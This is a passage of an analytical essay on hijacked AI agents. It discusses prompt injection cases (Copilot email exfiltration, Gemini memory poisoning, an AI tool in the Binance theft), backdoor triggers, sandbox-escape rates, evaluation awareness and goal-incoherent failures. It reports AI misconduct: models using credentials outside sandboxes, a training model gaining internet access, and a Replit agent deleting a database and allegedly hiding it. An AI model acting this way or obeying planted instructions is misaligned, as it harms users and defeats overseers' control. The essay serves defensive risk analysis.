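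| Description | Aims to list | If the first route is blocked | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | The system's one goal, such as obeying every instruction | It looks for another way to carry out the instruction | Train it towards a different goal |
| Deceived agent | The host's goal and the deceiver's | It may try again, and may tell the user about the problem | Help it to tell who wrote each text |
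| Host plus intruder | The host's goal and the intruding goal | It tries another way and may hide the attempt | Remove the intruding goal, then test under the conditions that brought it out |
| No goal | None | It fails or repeats itself | Find what sets off the behaviour and change the response |

OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security, lists hijacking first among the ten main risks for AI agents. Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the project's leaders, defines agent goal hijack in *Agentic Security* as what happens when an agent "gets steered toward someone else's objectives". In his example, an attacker emails a company a message with a hidden instruction. When an employee later asks Microsoft's Copilot assistant to summarise the thread, Copilot instead sends earlier emails and attachments out of the company.

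This definition assigns the aim to the attacker, but Sotiropoulos also says the attack works because agents "interpret text as intent", which is a weakness of the agent. OWASP therefore treats a hijack as a property of both the attacker and the agent. It has been less consistent about whether the agent's goal changes. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) used the name "Agent Behavior Hijacking" when it announced the list, and Sotiropoulos's slides use both names. "Behaviour" is the safer word, because a deceived agent does what the attacker wants even though its goal hasn't changed.

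Another entry on the list, rogue agents, covers agents that depart from their intended purpose and start to act independently. Sotiropoulos gives repeated injections as one possible cause and gradual drift in behaviour as another. An analyst could therefore record the same incident as either a goal hijack or a rogue agent. If the agent stops misbehaving once someone deletes the planted text, goal hijack seems the better choice.

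### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The goal of stealing the money clearly belongs to the thieves. It explains both the sham interviews and the use of the hijacked tool, so we don't need to suppose that the tool also wanted to steal. This holds whether the tool mistook the thieves for someone it should obey or simply followed whatever instructions it received, though Binance would need to know which to repair the tool.

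The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element in the hack and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, the thieves might have looked for another way in if the tool had been better defended. An analyst who asks whether a hijacked system will find another route should therefore ask the same about its hijackers.

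### What Anthropic and OpenAI assess

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the release, explains that Anthropic presented its assessment of alignment risk as changes to an earlier argument. That argument, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, consists of eight claims.

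Most of these claims are about the model. Anthropic separately considers known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment, and unknown context-dependent misalignment. A backdoor would be context-dependent, while a malicious persona that could appear in answers to any question seems closer to pervasive. The last claim, that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, also concerns insiders or outsiders who might introduce it.

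None of the eight claims is specifically about prompt injection. A deceived assistant can do serious harm even if its values are exactly what its developers intended, so showing that a model is well aligned doesn't show that it is hard to hijack. An analyst would need a separate entry for hijacking that lists the attackers' aims.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 has a section headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". The August claims instead concern how widely misalignment appears and whether anyone knows about it. The August wording seems better for analyzing hijacks, because an analyst can establish that a model misbehaves only in certain contexts without first settling whether it has a coherent goal there.

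Anthropic left five of the eight claims unchanged for Mythos 5.2, including the one about deliberately engineered misalignment. It accepted that the model's greater abilities weakened parts of the argument against unknown misalignment, but not enough to change the conclusion. thezvi mostly agrees, but worries that updating an old argument this way encourages people to keep repeating it after it stops being credible.

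Anthropic had already raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment once, from very low to low, in the document that accompanied Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It did so because disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers both the model and its attackers. Its headings for research and internal use are about containing models, testing their alignment and monitoring them, while one heading for public release combines misuse and misalignment. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI watches internally for behaviours such as getting around security restrictions and sending sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. An assistant might do either for an attacker or for reasons of its own, so OpenAI can look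 for these behaviours without first knowing whose aim they serve.

The analyst still has to work out the aim afterwards. IT之家 also describes an incident in September 2026, when a research model in training used a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家 mentions no outside attacker. If there was none, the analyst must look for an explanation in the model and its training, and listing outsiders' aims would not help prevent the next incident.

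### How many copies share the goal?

Developers run many copies of the same model at once, and the number a hijack affects depends mainly on where it is stored. A planted email affects only the agents that read it, while a backdoor is in every copy with the same weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two products are one underlying model with different safeguards, so a hidden goal trained into that model would presumably be in both.

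An agent's saved memory falls between the two. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which an attacker got text into the assistant's long-term memory, where it was still affecting the assistant's behaviour weeks later. The weights had not changed, so the attack would not have affected other users' assistants unless they had saved the same text.

How many copies fail together matters even when the average harm is the same. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of the email assistant, and an attacker sends each of them a planted message that works 0.5% of the time. If the results are independent, an average of 5 copies will leak a file, and the chance that more than 15 will is below 1 in 10,000. Now suppose there is a 0.5% chance that the model has a backdoor that always works, and that the attacker sends every copy the trigger. The average is still 5, but there is a 99.5% chance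 that no copy leaks a file and a 0.5% chance that all 1,000 do.

An analyst who records only the average would treat these as equal risks. A company could probably survive a few leaks and learn from them, but the backdoor gives no warning before it affects every copy. Some triggers don't require the attacker to contact each copy. In *Sleeper Agents*, the model wrote insecure code when the prompt stated a particular year, and the year would change for all copies at once.

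In its August claims, Anthropic also considers widespread faults harder to contain. It says catastrophic harm from context-dependent misalignment is "likely to be mitigated", but harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. One possible reason is that a company can't rely on one copy of a model to catch another if both always have the same fault.

### Two hundred attempts at 0.5%

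An attacker who fails once can try again. Suppose each attempt to hijack an agent succeeds with probability 0.5%, the lowest rate for any model in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied. The probability of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is

$$1-(1-0.005)^{200}=1-0.367=0.633,$$

or about 63%. After about 600 attempts it would be 95%. Halving the rate to 0.25% would still leave a 39% chance of a success in 200 attempts.

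This calculation doesn't depend on the model's own goal. The agent's goal could be to serve its user in every run, and it could drop the planted instruction as soon as something blocked it, without changing the result. The attacker is the one who persists, sending another message after seeing one fail. So even if an analyst has shown that a model never keeps trying on an attacker's behalf, the analysis should assume that the attacker will keep trying.

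The 63% estimate assumes that attempts are independent, and it could be too low or too high. An attacker who learns from failures should do better. But the 0.5% might be an average over 200 settings, where the attack always succeeds in one and never in the others. In that case, even 200 attempts in any of the others would achieve nothing. An analyst therefore needs to know how the successes were distributed across settings, as well as how many there were.

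The model's persistence matters once a hijack has begun. If the mail server rejects the stranger's address, an agent that readily works around obstacles could do more damage than one that stops. Anthropic has tested similar behavior in models that had not been hijacked. Help Net Security describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running a model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

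These sandbox tests measured how far the model would go to complete an ordinary task. A deceived agent mistakes the attacker's request for an ordinary task, so we might expect similar restraint when the request is blocked. We have less reason to expect restraint if the system has an intruding goal, because training may have taught restraint only to the host. If the deceived-agent description of prompt injection is right, the results are therefore more reassuring about prompt injection than about a backdoor.

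### A hundred thousand clean tests

Suppose a developer tests a model 100,000 times, never includes the trigger, and never sees a failure. If the true failure rate on such inputs is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{100{,}000}$. Setting it equal to 5% gives the usual upper bound:

$$(1-p)^{100{,}000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{100{,}000}.$$

If the ordinary failure rate were any higher than this, the developer would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Seeing none is strong evidence about ordinary inputs, but the failure rate under the trigger could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

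The single-agent description makes it easy to overlook this. An analyst who assumes that the model always has one goal will treat every test as evidence about that goal, and may report 3 in 100,000 as the upper bound on the whole system's failure rate. If the analyst takes a second goal seriously, they will report that bound only for inputs without the trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in 1 of every 10,000 real inputs and always works. It alone would cause 10 failures per 100,000 inputs, more than three times the bound.

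More realistic tests would reveal such a trigger if it occurred by accident. If the developer had drawn the 100,000 tests from real use, about 10 of them would have contained it, and the chance of missing it would be about 1 in 22,000. Sampling this way could find a trigger such as a reference to the sea, which set off misaligned answers in the model trained on poisoned fish recipes. But an attacker can choose a phrase that nobody uses and keep it secret until the attack. Sampling from real use would then miss it however many tests the developer ran.

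The test itself can work like a trigger if a model behaves better when it thinks it is being evaluated. All 100,000 tests might then contain a cue that is absent in ordinary use. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic thinks this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic also uses evidence from outside such tests, including monitoring during training and interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity. In its August report, it acknowledged that models might recognise evaluations more often than it believes and that some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find than it expects.

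OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends that developers document the safety of a training run before continuing it, and eventually produce safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. It says these arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. A safety case for a model that might be hijacked would need to specify which inputs the tests covered, as well as the number of tests and the failure rate.

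The kind of hijack also determines which tests are useful. For prompt injection, the developer knows roughly what to look for and can measure how often attackers succeed. For a suspected backdoor, searching for the trigger is more useful than running another 100,000 ordinary tests. For a persona, questions on subjects far from the training data are the most informative, because emergent misalignment shows up there.

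### When a failure has no goal

All of this may give goals too large a part. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong goal or because they are "a hot mess" and do things that further no goal at all. They give each model the same question many times and divide its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{total variance}}{\text{total error}}.$$

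Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose errors are all inconsistent with one another. A model that makes fewer errors can have a higher score, because the score depends on the kind of errors and not on their number.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on programming tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety, usually with at least 30 samples for each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this result. The researchers therefore also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The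 longer attempts were much more incoherent but about equally accurate.

Larger models weren't consistently more coherent. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became more coherent, while their errors on the hardest questions tended to become less coherent, although that second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it.

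Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a misaligned goal. An analyst should therefore include failures in which the system pursues no goal. One possible example, which Sotiropoulos lists under rogue agents, is an agent on the programming platform Replit that invented a maintenance task and deleted a customer's production database. The customer accused the agent of hiding the deletion and lying about it. Concealment might suggest a goal, but we could be confident only if we saw the agent conceal things repeatedly and adapt how it did so to the circumstances.

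Before applying these results to hijacks, we need to check what the variance is taken over. Hägele and colleagues keep the model and task fixed and vary the random choices the model makes as it writes, whereas many uses of the formula compare results from retraining a model several times. For the two sets of multiple-choice questions, they also vary the worked examples in the prompt. They don't compare prompts that contain a trigger or a planted instruction with prompts that don't.

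That comparison can make a perfectly consistent backdoor look incoherent. Suppose a model always succeeds without the trigger and always fails with it, and 10% of the tests contain the trigger. Counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.9, so the squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total error is 0.10, and the error-incoherence is 90%. If the analyst measures only the triggered tests, the variance and the error-incoherence are both 0. The model is the same in both cases, and an observer who knew about the trigger could have predicted every failure.

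An analyst should measure clean and hijacked runs separately. In the earlier invented example, the email assistant sends the file in 60% of runs with planted text. Measured against the user's aim of keeping the file private, its error is 0.60, with a squared bias of 0.36 and a variance of 0.24, so the error-incoherence is 40%. Measured against the attacker's aim, the error is 0.40 and the variance is still 0.24, so the error-incoherence is 60%. The same behaviour is more or less coherent depending on whose aim it is measured against. Hägele and colleagues note that bias is meaningful only relative to a target, which is why they chose tasks with clear right answers.

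They also caution that they don't think their tasks involved badly specified training objectives. When the objective is wrong, they worry that consistent errors would increasingly dominate as models improve. A backdoor is such a case, because its training examples reward the wrong behaviour whenever the trigger is present. Their results therefore give little reason to expect a capable backdoored model to misbehave at random.

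Even random failures can serve a goal if someone can repeat the attempt and keep the successes. An assistant that leaks a file once in 200 runs, for no consistent reason, would be no good at planning thefts, but a thief could still get the file by running it repeatedly. Analysts who conclude that a model's failures have no goal should check whether an attacker could use those failures for a goal of their own.

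The choice of repair depends on this too. Averaging several attempts at the same question reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged, and Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini by averaging up to 32 answers. Suppose a developer runs the email assistant nine times on each message and follows the majority. If planted text makes the assistant choose to send the file in 30% of runs, the majority will choose to send it only about 10% of the time. But if the rate is 60%, the majority will choose to send it about 73% of the time, so majority voting would make the hijack more reliable. Voting would also require the developer to collect the decisions before any of the runs acted, because a sent file can't be recalled.

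### Does blaming the attacker excuse the host?

Attributing the aim to an attacker can seem to understate the responsibility of the hijacked system and the company that built it, since the attack would have failed if the system had ignored the attacker's text. Milanov and Khlaaf at the AI Now Institute place the fault in the model. They tested AI agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI on checking untrusted software for security problems, a task that companies advertise. Instructions planted in the software got the agents to run an attacker's code on the user's machine. Milanov and Khlaaf argue that no repair to the model can solve the problem, because current models can't distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions.

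The objection is right that an analyst must not stop at the attacker, but whose aim a behaviour serves is a separate question from who should have prevented it. A burglar's aims explain why the jewellery was taken and the books were left, while a weak lock explains how the burglar got in. A risk analysis needs both kinds of explanation, because what attackers want helps predict which files they will go after, and how easily the model mistakes a stranger for its user helps predict how often they will succeed.

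The claim that models can't tell data from instructions is too strong. In tests by Dong and colleagues, GLM-5.2 did most of what its users asked and almost nothing that attackers asked, which would be hard to explain if it could not distinguish data from instructions at all. Developers have also made some models much more resistant to these attacks than others, so part of the weakness is within their control.

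However, the AI Now Institute recommends against using any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, and this advice doesn't depend on the stronger claim. As the first calculation shows, a model that makes the distinction correctly 99.5% of the time will probably fail at least once against an attacker who can try 200 times. A company that knows this and still gives the agent access to its payments shares responsibility with the thief.

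Calling the goal an "intruder" is most misleading as an excuse when no outsider took part. Suppose a developer accidentally trains a model on bad medical advice and a malicious character emerges. Describing the model as a host with an intruding goal might still help to predict some of its answers, but the character was mostly there already and the developer's data strengthened it. Whoever chose the data and released the model is responsible.
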